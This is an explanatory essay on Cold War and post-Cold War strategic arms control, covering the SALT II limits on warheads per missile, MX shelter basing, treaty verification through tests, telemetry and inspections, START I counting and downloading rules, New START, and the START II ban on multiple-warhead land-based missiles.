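By 1978 the two sides were arguing over which new missiles each could build and how much each could modify its old ones. The Soviet Union wanted one new ICBM with a single warhead. The United States had no use for such a missile and wanted to keep the ten-warhead MX. A cap on warheads mattered to both questions, because a ban on new types would achieve little if a country could rebuild an old missile to carry twice as many warheads.

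The Soviet side raised the idea in May 1978, proposing that modernising an existing missile type could not increase its RVs. Vance responded in a statement to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva on 12 July, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints in full. He welcomed the Soviet rule and asked each side to specify how many RVs it had tested on each type. He also proposed limiting any new ICBM to ten RVs and any new SLBM to 14.

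These limits were part of a package. Each side could test one new ICBM of either kind but could not deploy it before 1986. Each could also test and deploy one new SLBM, but neither could add RVs to existing SLBMs. Vance said the parts of the package could not be separated, and he refused any limit on the number of cruise missiles a bomber could carry.

Gromyko replied that afternoon with a different trade. The Soviet Union might let each side deploy one new ICBM, with one RV or several, and leave new SLBMs unlimited. In return the United States would have to accept Soviet terms on the issues that remained. Vance, in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported the next day that Gromyko had narrowed these to three:

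- the number of cruise missiles on each bomber
- the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Moscow insisted was not a strategic weapon
- the date by which both sides would reduce their forces from 2,400 launchers and bombers to 2,250

Gromyko agreed that a fractionation limit was "a sound principle" and belonged in the treaty, but he tied it to this exchange. He treated a cap on submarine missiles as a side issue for the delegations.

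In September Paul Warnke, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went to Moscow, where Georgy Korniyenko, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked how the freeze would work. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*, Warnke told Carter he had explained that it would apply to each missile type separately, so only the SS-18 could have ten RVs, while the SS-19 would stay at six and the SS-17 at four. If every existing Soviet ICBM could have had ten RVs, 820 of them could have carried 8,200 warheads without the Soviet Union using its one new type. Warnke also warned that if the treaty did not limit new SLBMs, either side could freely modify its existing ones and fit them with 14 RVs.

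The final treaty closely resembles Gromyko's trade. Each side could deploy one new ICBM with up to ten RVs. The treaty did not limit the number of new types of submarine missile, and existing types were subject only to the common ceiling of 14 RVs, not the freeze Vance had wanted. The Backfire was not counted in the totals. Vance also lost on cruise missiles, though the treaty allowed a generous average of 28 on each bomber equipped for them and up to 20 on any bomber of an existing type. The United States got the type-by-type freeze on ICBMs and kept the MX.

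The United States may have made a concession to get a freeze that the Soviet side had already proposed in May. But that opening proposal was not a commitment, and the freeze ruled out far more potential Soviet warheads than American ones.

### What the SS-18 could have carried

The Soviet Union had used the SS-18's great size to carry a few powerful warheads. Published estimates of their yield ranged from 600 kilotons to 1.5 megatons each. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, Soule and Davison (1979) calculated that a missile of that size could in theory deliver the same payload as about 25 smaller warheads of 200 kilotons each, roughly the yield of those on the Minuteman III. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had mentioned a range of 20 to 40 warheads.

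With ten warheads each, 308 SS-18s carried 3,080. With 25 each, they would have carried 7,700, more than the 5,928 that the whole Soviet force of 820 MIRVed ICBMs could have carried under the treaty with its existing types. Brown's range of 20 to 40 per missile gives between 6,160 and 12,320. Soule and Davison used an estimate of 14 small warheads for the SS-17 and SS-19. With 14 on each of those missiles and 25 on each SS-18, the 820 missiles could have carried almost 15,000 warheads.

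These numbers are based on what the rockets could lift, and the Soviet Union was a long way from deploying such a force. It would have had to design, produce and extensively test thousands of new warheads. Smaller warheads have to land closer to the target, and accuracy tends to fall with each release during a flight. Soviet planners had also traditionally preferred large explosions. Soule and Davison therefore set their calculation in the 1990s and assumed that Soviet missiles would land within about 500 feet of their targets by then.

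The treaty would have expired well before that. It would have affected such a force mainly by delaying the tests. Soule and Davison thought this delay was valuable because once the Soviet Union had tested a missile with many small warheads, the United States might never be able to confirm that the Soviets had not deployed them.

### Why the MX shelters depended on the limit

Thousands of extra Soviet warheads would have added little to an attack on the 1,054 American silos. The Soviets needed only 2,108 warheads to aim two at each silo, and fratricide made a third or fourth warhead much less useful. The extra warheads mattered because of the plan for protecting the MX.

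The Carter administration wanted to hide a small number of MX missiles among a much larger number of concrete shelters. Crews would move the missiles secretly and carry dummies of the same weight to the empty shelters. An attacker who could not tell which shelters were empty would have to aim at all of them. If S is the number of shelters, W the number of attacking warheads, r the share of them that work, and k the chance that a working warhead destroys its shelter, then:

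share of missiles surviving = 1 − (W × r × k) / S

The formula assumes no more than one warhead per shelter. Soule and Davison gave an example with 200 missiles in 6,460 shelters. The Soviet Union attacks with 4,000 warheads, of which 85 percent work, and each of those has a 95 percent chance of destroying its shelter. The attack destroys 3,230 shelters, or half, so 100 missiles survive, carrying 1,000 warheads. With 6,000 Soviet warheads, the attack destroys 4,845 shelters and only 50 missiles survive.

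In both cases the attacker has a poor exchange ratio, since it uses four warheads for each one it destroys. But a country with enough warheads can accept that, and fractionation was the cheapest way for the Soviet Union to get them. Better accuracy would hardly have helped the Soviet Union, because each warhead could destroy only one shelter.

Soule and Davison calculated the cost, in 1980 dollars, of keeping 1,000 MX warheads safe from Soviet forces of different sizes in the 1990s.

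| Soviet MIRVed ICBM force | Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820 missiles, existing loads | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | $35 billion |
| 820 missiles, a new ten-warhead type replaces the SS-17 and SS-19 | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | $41 billion |
| 820 missiles, many small warheads on each | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | $48 billion |
| 1,400 missiles, existing loads | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | $45 billion |
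| 1,400 missiles, many small warheads on each | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | $63 billion |

SALT II allowed only the first two of these forces. Lifting the limit on warheads per missile while holding the number of missiles at 820 adds about 9,000 Soviet warheads. Lifting only the limit on missiles adds about 3,200. In this calculation, the freeze on warheads per missile therefore protected the shelters more than the ceiling of 820 missiles did. The two costs differ less than the warhead totals because the United States could build shelters closer together, and so more cheaply, against smaller warheads.

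The government planned on a similar scale. The Department of Defense's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (1979) includes a plan for 200 missiles of the largest size that SALT II allowed, spread among 5,200 shelters. According to the Office of the Historian, Carter announced a version on 7 September 1979 with 200 missiles and 23 shelters for each, or 4,600 shelters in all, at a projected cost of $33 billion. If the SS-18s had carried 25 warheads apiece, the Soviet Union could have aimed one at every shelter and had 3,100 left.

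The shelters might still have protected the MX without the limit, but at additional cost. Soule and Davison estimated that a large warhead on a new missile cost the Soviet Union up to $8 million, while the United States could offset it for about $3 million. Offsetting a small warhead cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million, which they thought was probably no more than the Soviet Union would pay to add one. But they doubted that cost would be decisive if Soviet leaders badly wanted the ability to destroy the MX.

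The limit was also not enough by itself, because SALT II did not cap the total number of missiles a country could produce and store away from its silos. Soule and Davison calculated that if the Soviet Union had found a way to fire 4,500 hidden warheads, the United States would have needed 11,000 shelters instead of 5,500, which would have cost up to $14 billion more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* later described a Soviet exercise in reloading SS-18 silos over five days. A congressional critic took the exercise as proof that the Soviet Union was building more missiles than it had silos.

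The treaty's limits also ran only to 31 December 1985, while the Pentagon expected the first missiles to be in their shelters in fiscal year 1986 and the last in 1990. The United States would have been building thousands of shelters on the assumption that a later treaty would extend the freeze, but the Reagan administration cancelled them in 1981.

### Whether the freeze came too late

The critics' best argument was that the treaty left the Soviet Union with enough SS-18 warheads to attack every American silo. It could keep 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads against 1,054 silos. It could aim two at every silo and have 972 left, without using its SS-17s and SS-19s. Soule and Davison expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the American silo force by the early to middle 1980s. Bunn and Tsipis later estimated that two SS-19 warheads per silo would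 destroy 72 percent, still most of the force.

Rowny, an army general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, argued more broadly in a later interview that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with about 6,000 ICBM warheads to 2,000 American ones, and three and a half times the throw-weight. He also feared that the provisions would set precedents the United States could not recover from in later talks. He said he did not object to arms control itself.

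Other critics complained that warheads would keep increasing under the treaty. Jeffrey Barlow's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments*, a collection of quotations that the Heritage Foundation published in September 1979, includes a forecast by Paul Nitze, a former member of the SALT delegation, that Soviet warheads would double between the beginning of 1978 and the end of 1985 while American warheads increased by half. *The SALT Process*, an essay from the same period by a veteran of four administrations, also predicted that Soviet warheads would double.

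The freeze stopped each missile type from gaining warheads but did not stop a country from replacing old missiles with newer types. In early 1979 the Soviet Union had about 500 MIRVed ICBMs and was adding 125 a year, mostly to replace single-warhead missiles. It could continue until it reached the limit of 820, probably in 1982.

George Seignious, who had succeeded Warnke, defended the treaty by estimating that without it the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 MIRVed ICBMs by 1985 instead of 820. Vance told the Senate that without the treaty the Soviet Union could have several thousand more individual weapons than the treaty allowed. According to The Washington Post's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*, Democratic senator John Culver argued that the warhead limits largely cancelled out the Soviet advantage in throw-weight, because they kept the Soviet Union from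 using its big rockets to carry more warheads.

Senator Henry Jackson denied that the treaty was equal. He said a team of giants and a team of dwarfs could have the same number of players and still not be evenly matched. Brown answered that the teams would be equal if the dwarfs were just as strong and agile.

John Lehman, a critic who later became Secretary of the Navy, disputed the comparison. He argued that the treaty permitted everything that high and growing Soviet spending would have paid for anyway. By his account, the Soviet Union would probably have no more than 900 MIRVed ICBMs without a treaty. This is hard to reconcile with its deployment rate of 125 a year, which would have taken it past 900 during 1982. However, deployment might have slowed anyway, and Seignious's figure was also a guess.

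The critics were right about the silos, because by May 1979 the Soviet Union had already tested everything it needed to threaten them. Only a reduction, which the Carter administration had sought in 1977 and failed to get, could have changed that. Culver's argument holds for the shelters, where each extra Soviet warhead mattered. Much of the freeze's practical value therefore depended on a shelter system that the United States had not yet built and later abandoned.

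### Seven years without ratification

On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never took it up again. According to the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* summary, Carter announced later that year that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982, President Ronald Reagan promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

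In 1984 and 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had broken its commitment to SALT II, but in June 1985 he chose to keep to its limits for the time being. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* records part of the debate. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said that the policy rested on reciprocity and that there was clear evidence of Soviet violations. He asked whether it was right to keep promoting the idea that even flawed agreements served the national interest.

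On 26 May 1986, almost five months after the treaty would have expired, Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He said he expected no appreciable growth in the size of those forces and that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

There is less evidence about compliance with the RV limits. The best-known American charges of Soviet violations concerned other rules, mainly those on a second new type of ICBM and the coding of test signals. Norris and Cochran's estimate of 6,420 Soviet ICBM warheads in 1985 fits the limits. A force of 820 MIRVed missiles with the permitted loads and about 580 single-warhead ICBMs would have had about 6,500. But this is weak evidence of compliance, because Norris and Cochran generally assumed that each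 missile carried its known full load, so a secret increase would not have appeared in their figures.

In March 1979 American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had tested a version of the SS-18 able to deliver more than ten warheads, apparently without releasing more than ten. Air & Space Forces Magazine later wrote that the missile had been tested for the release of 14. The flights described in the March reports took place before the cut-off date, when no rule counted rehearsed releases, and both governments still listed ten as the most warheads tested on the SS-18. If the reports were right, the Soviet Union complied with the letter of the freeze but had already rehearsed releasing more warheads than it allowed.

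Even full compliance would not prove that the treaty kept Soviet missiles to ten warheads each. The Soviet preference for large warheads and the cost of new ones were also reasons not to add more, and after 1981 there were no MX shelters for extra warheads to attack.

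## How warheads per missile were counted and checked

A missile's reentry vehicles (RVs) sit under a nose cone, and the missile sits under a silo lid or inside a submarine. Satellites can photograph the silo but not show how many RVs are inside. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), SALT I restricted launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of the limits of monitoring.

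SALT II restricted reentry vehicles without on-site inspections. Its rules relied on flight tests, because a government needs to test a missile before it can trust it and can't easily hide the tests. Each country watched the other's tests with satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations. Radar could track the objects that a missile released, and radio receivers could pick up telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test.

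### Counting every missile of a type alike

A test shows what one missile can do, but not what the missile in a particular silo is carrying. SALT II dealt with this through a type rule. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, the rule has four steps:

1. A country tests a missile with two or more independently aimed RVs.
2. From then on, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if the country has also tested the type with a single RV.
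3. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for that missile counts as a MIRVed launcher, whatever is in it.
4. The other country counts those launchers in satellite photographs, and the total goes towards the ceilings of 1,200 and 820.

Once one launcher was seen to hold or fire a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those used for tests and training. A country therefore gained nothing by claiming that some of its missiles carried only one warhead.

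The fourth step works only if launchers for different missiles look different. The treaty required any launcher built or converted after it entered into force to have visible features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles, and set the same requirement for submarines. It also banned shelters that hid silos from satellites, and any attempt during a test to conceal which missile belonged to which launcher.

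Even when a silo was clearly visible, settling what it was for could take years. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper critical of the talks, recounts one case. In 1973 American intelligence found about 150 new Soviet silos with the doors and suspension equipment of missile launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were underground control centres. The United States accepted this explanation only in early 1977, after two years of discussions and a review of its intelligence.

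### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule caused a long dispute over two missile fields in Ukraine. Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, told Kissinger that Derazhnya and Pervomaysk had 180 launchers between them, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the six-warhead SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which was not MIRVed. American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each type. Soviet negotiators said that most launchers held SS-11s or other missiles without MIRVs.

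If the Soviet figure was correct, counting all 180 silos as MIRVed would credit the Soviet Union with more than 90 MIRVed missiles that it did not have. If the United States accepted the figure, it would rely on a claim it could not check, and any of the silos could later receive an SS-19 without looking different.

When Gromyko met Carter in September 1977, he conceded that every launcher in both fields would be included in the ceiling of 820, and described the decision as painful. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he still called the American question "artificially contrived" and insisted that satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart. In return for the concession, he expected the United States not to seek a separate limit on MIRVs for heavy missiles. The treaty names both fields.

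The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the Soviet allowance for MIRVed ICBMs. The rule shifted an American intelligence problem onto the Soviet Union, which had built identical silos for different missiles and so had to count them all as launchers of MIRVed missiles. The disadvantage was partly temporary, since the Soviet Union could replace the SS-11s with SS-19s and use the allowance in full.

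### Rules against disguised tests

Once the limits depended on tests, each country had a reason to test its missiles with fewer RVs than they could carry. It could develop a missile able to carry 15 RVs, test it with ten, and add the other five in a crisis. SALT II had several rules against this.

The bus, the platform that releases the RVs, could go through the manoeuvres for releasing 15 RVs while dropping only ten, which would give its designers most of the information they needed. The treaty therefore counted every manoeuvre for aiming and releasing an RV, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". A missile with a limit of ten could perform no more than ten such manoeuvres. Releasing decoys did not count, provided that the missile used a different procedure for it, so radar operators had to distinguish two kinds of small movement from a great distance.

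SALT II also set a minimum weight for RVs on existing ICBMs that carried several. No RV could weigh less than the lightest one already tested on that type of missile. Suppose that a missile can carry 4,000 kilograms of RVs and has flown with ten of 400 kilograms each. Without this rule, its owner could test ten new RVs of 200 kilograms, which would comply with a limit of ten but leave room for ten more.

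Missiles with one RV needed separate rules because some had an aiming device that resembled a bus. On those missiles, the RV had to weigh at least half of the throw-weight. Two such RVs would use up all the throw-weight and leave nothing for the aiming device, so the owner could not simply add a second. If a missile had no such device, its RV could be no lighter than the lightest RV on any of that country's MIRVed ICBMs. This made it harder to develop a small new RV on an old single-warhead missile and then transfer it to a larger missile.

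A country might also rebuild an old missile to carry more warheads and claim it was still the same type. Under the treaty, an ICBM became a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of fuel. The 5 percent rule made an exception for a missile that became lighter because it carried fewer RVs. Each country could have only one new type. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* listed the definition of a new type among the last issues that Vance and the Soviet government had to settle.

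All these rules assumed that a test could reveal a missile's capacity, which Carter doubted. He told Gromyko in 1977 that the United States could not be sure whether a new missile in a test had MIRVs or one warhead. Gromyko had understood that both sides could tell the difference, and he asked what had changed. Carter explained that a country could test a new rocket and later fit it with MIRVs already tested on another, so he wanted to ban tests of all new ICBMs. Gromyko was not persuaded and asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" The treaty allowed each country one new type, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

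Watching tests was also little help with a missile such as the Minuteman III, which had already flown with more reentry vehicles than it carried in service.

### Coded test signals

Radar shows where a missile and its RVs go. Telemetry adds information from inside the missile, such as its acceleration and the moments when its stages and RVs separate. Analysts can use the acceleration to estimate the weight the missile is carrying. The two governments therefore argued at length over whether a country could encrypt its telemetry.

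The Heritage Foundation's paper uses the SS-20, a Soviet mobile intermediate-range missile, to show what was at stake. The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted the missile's test data. American analysts broke the code and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, the SS-20 could have reached intercontinental range. Radar alone would have shown a shorter-range missile behaving as expected.

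American negotiators asked that neither side encrypt the data needed to check the treaty. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, wanted a complete ban on encryption, but the negotiators did not seek one. At a meeting in December 1978, Vance recalled Gromyko saying the day before that they could agree on a principle "banning denial of telemetry that impedes verification", and repeated the American wording for it. Gromyko stressed that the Soviet wording also created an obligation, and added that the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about compliance, could consider any disputes. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported on 23 December that he had also told Gromyko that the Soviet practice of 29 July would break even the Soviet version of the rule, and Gromyko did not contradict him.

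Vance may have taken that silence for agreement, but the Soviet Union encrypted the data from another SS-18 test the same month. According to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the test took place while Vance was meeting the Soviet side. According to another, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, the United States warned that the same conduct under a treaty would count as a violation. Moscow had not replied when the article appeared, and some officials already considered the agreed wording ambiguous.

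The final text allowed each country to encrypt telemetry except when this impeded verification. Rowny, in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the wording a "Catch 22". To object to an encrypted signal, the United States would have to argue that it contained information the United States needed. It could hardly prove this without having read the signal, and naming the missing information would reveal what its receivers could normally collect. Under the rule, a country could legitimately complain about extensive encryption, but in practice the country that ran the test still decided what the other could read.

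START I replaced this with a much stricter rule, described in the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. A country had to broadcast all the measurements made on board a missile during a test, and could not encrypt them, jam them or send them in a beam too narrow for others to receive. It then had to provide the tapes, a record of the missile's acceleration, and enough explanation for others to find the signals that showed each RV separating.

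Each country could withhold data from the front of the missile on up to 11 test flights a year, under tight conditions. To prevent abuse, the treaty banned sending data about the rocket or the bus through an RV's own transmitter, where encryption was sometimes allowed. The countries no longer had to prove that they needed a particular signal. The exchange still covered only test flights, and a missile on duty in its silo sends no telemetry.

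### Fixed numbers under START I

The maximum from past tests was a useful ceiling for SALT II, but START I required deep cuts in warheads, so the two sides needed a starting count to measure the cuts against. They agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, a method known as attribution. According to the commentary, "warhead" in START I is a unit of account, while "reentry vehicle" means the physical object. An SS-18 counted as ten warheads regardless of how many reentry vehicles it carried.

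The two governments agreed on most of the warhead counts at a summit in Washington in December 1987. Some differed from the SALT II test records. The Minuteman III, for example, counted as three warheads rather than seven. Under these counts, the United States had 8,210 missile warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 9,416. Each had to reduce its total to 4,900 within seven years after the treaty entered into force.

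A missile developed later would count as the largest number of RVs it had carried in any test, again including release manoeuvres in which nothing came off. For most designs there was also a minimum, which both sides called the 40 percent rule:

minimum number of warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest RV tested, rounded down

The commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and RVs of 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for 4.4 RVs, so the missile counts as at least four warheads even if its owner has tested it with only two. RVs make up about half of the throw-weight on modern missiles, but the Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient.

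Attribution made the totals easy to verify. Each country could count the other's launchers from space and multiply by the agreed numbers. But the result was correct only if no missile carried more RVs than its attributed number. The treaty prohibited both sides from testing or deploying missiles with more RVs than that, and it allowed inspectors to check for violations.

### Looking under the nose cone

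START I gave each side ten RV inspections a year, starting 165 days after the treaty entered into force. Inspectors went to a missile or submarine base and chose a missile. The host opened it and let them view the front section, which holds the RVs. Covers could hide the shape of the RVs as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors only had to confirm that the missile carried no more RVs than the number attributed to its type, so an SS-18 with eight RVs would have complied, but one with eleven would have violated the treaty.

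Ten inspections a year could cover only a small part of each force. If inspectors choose at random and a share f of the missiles carries extra RVs, the chance that k inspections find at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The table applies this formula to ten inspections, the allowance for one year, and to fifty, the allowance for five.

| Share of missiles with extra RVs | After 10 inspections | After 50 inspections |
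|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent |
| 20 percent | 89 percent | almost 100 percent |

If a country with 1,000 missiles put four extra RVs on 50 of them, it would gain 200 warheads, about 4 percent of the 4,900 it was allowed. It would face a 40 percent risk of being caught each year. Cheating on a larger scale would add more warheads, but inspectors would almost certainly detect it within a few years. These figures hold only if the country can't steer inspectors away from the missiles it has altered.

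Several treaty rules protected that assumption. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from RV inspections, so each country could keep no more than two in dry dock near each base. The treaty also banned underground shelters that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had once been building three. A country could not call for an RV inspection at a base whose mobile missiles had left for a declared exercise, but the treaty limited the number and length of these exercises and allowed a different kind of inspection afterwards.

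START I also allowed each side 15 visits a year to check the declared numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers at a site, and three a year to sites that the other side had closed. But only the RV inspections could show how many warheads a missile carried.

### The problem of uploading

An inspection shows only what a missile carries that day, not what it will carry six months later. If a country has 100 missiles with ten RVs each and removes four RVs from each missile, its total falls by 400 warheads, but it still has the missiles and may be storing the 400 RVs nearby.

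Putting removed warheads back on a missile, known as uploading, takes time and skilled crews. It requires no new silos or rockets, and no flight test, because the missile has already flown with ten warheads. Much of the work looks like ordinary maintenance. An opponent that had made its own cuts by destroying missiles and silos would have to build new ones to respond. The country with the half-empty missiles could therefore leave the treaty and quickly gain a large lead.

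The simplest solution would have been to give no credit for removing RVs. But both governments wanted some credit. The United States was interested in keeping its Minuteman IIIs with fewer warheads on each, and the Soviet Union had already reduced one of its submarine missiles. START I therefore allowed downloading within limits:

- The reductions that a country could claim on all its missiles together came to no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time.
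- Within that total, the United States could download the Minuteman III and two other existing types. The Soviet Union could claim credit for the SS-N-18 submarine missile and could download two other existing types.
- On the two other types, a country could remove no more than four warheads from each missile and no more than 500 in all.
- The Soviet Union could not download the SS-18 at all.
- Neither country could download missiles of a new type.

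The total of 1,250 limited how many removed warheads a country could put back. If a country at the limit of 4,900 missile warheads put back all 1,250, it would have 6,150, an increase of about a quarter. The limit of four removals per missile kept a country from holding a large force of nearly empty missiles. Because the rules excluded the SS-18, the Soviet Union could reduce its count of heavy-missile warheads only by eliminating missiles.

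Other rules made uploading slower. RVs are mounted on a platform with a fixed number of places. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, removing even one warhead required this. To upload later, the country would first have to manufacture replacements for the old platforms.

The rule on destroying platforms was the weakest. The commentary acknowledges that the treaty did not define a platform, that each side could decide what to destroy, and that nobody had a right to check. An inspector could see the platform on a particular missile but could not tell whether the old ones were in storage.

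The treatment of the SS-N-18 shows how much the two sides relied on assurances. In 1987 they had agreed to count the missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said that every SS-N-18 now carried three and that they had destroyed all the platforms that held seven. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter and added that the new front sections could not hold more than three. The United States agreed to count three warheads per missile, but counted the four-warhead reduction on each one against the Soviet allowance of 1,250. The Soviet Union had 224 of these missiles, so this used up 896 and left 354 for other types.

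Two further rules helped inspectors and discouraged downloading. ICBMs of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, and submarine missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers could not share an ocean. An inspector who found six RVs on a missile at a base where the attributed number was three would not have to consider whether that missile was allowed more. Once a country had downloaded an ICBM other than the Minuteman III to, for example, six warheads, it could not deploy any new type of ICBM with more than six. The same rule applied separately to submarine missiles. START II would have changed some of these restrictions.

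### New START and the actual number

New START, which was in force from 2011 to 2026, dropped attribution for missiles. Each country declared how many RVs were on its deployed missiles, and that number counted towards the limit of 1,550 warheads. The treaty did not restrict downloading or require countries to destroy platforms.

The difference is large for partly empty missiles. If a country has 100 missiles with room for ten RVs each and puts three on each, New START counts 300 warheads. Under START I, the same force would count as 1,000 if the type had an attributed number of ten and the country claimed no credit for downloading. The New START figure better describes what the country could fire that day, but it leaves out the 700 empty places, which the country could legally fill if it made reductions elsewhere to stay below 1,550 warheads.

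Satellites could no longer supply the total, because two identical silos might hold missiles with different numbers of RVs, so more depended on inspections. When inspectors arrived at an ICBM base, their hosts told them how many RVs were on each missile deployed there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts displayed its front section with covers over the RVs. The inspectors checked whether the count matched the declaration for that missile. If the hosts said that an object on the front section was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm it.

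This check was stricter than the one in START I, because a count below the declared number was also an error. The hosts also had to declare their numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose. A country that wanted to hide extra RVs would have to give a false number for every missile carrying them and hope that inspectors chose other missiles.

| Inspections allowed each year | START I | New START |
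|---|---|---|
| To count RVs on deployed missiles | 10 | 10, shared with bomber bases and combined with other checks |
| Other inspections with an annual quota | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 18 |

The odds of detection in the earlier table are upper limits for New START, because visits to bomber bases counted toward the same ten inspections. The smaller total was partly offset because inspectors could count both the RVs on a missile and the missiles at the base in a single visit, which had taken two inspections under START I. The two countries also exchanged telemetry on a few tests each year, but they no longer needed it to count warheads.

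New START's method required on-site inspections, which stopped long before the treaty ended. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before halting them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. They never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Each country could still use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but without an attributed number of warheads for each missile, it could no longer calculate the total number of warheads from that count.

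## START II: the ban on land-based missiles with more than one warhead

SALT II stopped missiles from gaining warheads, while START II would have removed missiles that both countries had already deployed. From 2003, neither the United States nor Russia could have had an ICBM with more than one warhead, although submarine missiles could have kept several. The two governments agreed on the outline in the first half of 1992 and signed the treaty in January 1993.

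The ban closely followed the theory of silo vulnerability, but it did not affect the two countries equally. At the end of 1994, the former Soviet force still had more than half of its strategic warheads on ICBMs that the treaty would have banned, compared with less than a fifth for the American force.

### From Bush's offer to the agreement of June 1992

President George H. W. Bush had proposed such a ban before the Soviet Union dissolved. According to the Office of the Historian, he suggested to Gorbachev in March 1990 that the talks following START I should eliminate all land-based missiles with MIRVs. He repeated the call in September 1991. The main missiles at stake, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), were the American MX and Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-18 and SS-24.

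Bush made an offer in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). If the former Soviet states gave up all their land-based MIRVed missiles, the United States would scrap its Peacekeepers (the MX's name in service), leave one warhead on each Minuteman, and cut the warheads on its submarine missiles by about a third.

Boris Yeltsin had written to Bush the day before with a more radical plan to eliminate every missile with MIRVs, at sea as well as on land. *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023) describes the letter along with other declassified American records. Yeltsin's public speech of 29 January did not mention MIRVs and instead called for cuts to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads on each side (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He proposed the total ban again at Camp David on 1 February, but Bush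 accepted only the part covering land-based missiles.

Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, had already told Secretary of State James Baker that the United States relied on its navy and Russia on its land forces, and that parity had to take account of this. He thought Bush's plan would leave "too many" American warheads on submarines. Baker replied that a total ban on MIRVs would be very expensive.

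The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *START II Treaty* (1995) describes how the two sides resolved the dispute. Yeltsin accepted the land-based ban in principle but considered the offer inequitable, and the United States agreed to deeper cuts at sea. Baker first had to win this argument in Washington, where Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a higher total because they had a long list of targets to cover. Baker recalled telling them that the Russians had offered to give up all MIRVed ICBMs without asking the same for submarine missiles, and that "no one else has ever come close".

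Bush and Yeltsin announced the result on 16 June. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Remarks With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia Announcing Strategic Arms Reductions* (1992), Yeltsin says Russia was leaving behind an "ominous parity" that had impoverished half its people. Each country could choose its own total between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, or go lower, so Russia did not have to match the US total. The next day, the two presidents signed a one-page outline, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Understanding on Reductions in Strategic Offensive Arms* (1992), which contains all the main numbers in the later treaty.

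### The American concessions of December 1992

The outline gave few details about what would happen to the missiles and silos. It required both countries to make their cuts by eliminating launchers under START I procedures or by removing warheads from existing missiles other than the SS-18. Russia would therefore have to blow up or dig out every SS-18 silo. It would also lose every SS-19, because START I allowed a country to remove at most four warheads from a missile, which would still leave two of the SS-19's six. The Americans were worried because the START I procedures usually required a country to destroy the silo but let it keep the missile.

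According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States sent a draft treaty in July. Russian officials raised objections in New York in September and in Moscow in October, then sent their own draft in November. The United States replied in mid-December, and the two sides then held two rounds of talks in Geneva before the end of the year.

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations identified two significant American concessions in those last weeks. Russia could keep 105 of its SS-19s with one warhead each, and it could put single-warhead missiles in 90 of the 154 SS-18 silos that would have remained under START I. In return, Russia agreed to destroy the SS-18 missiles.

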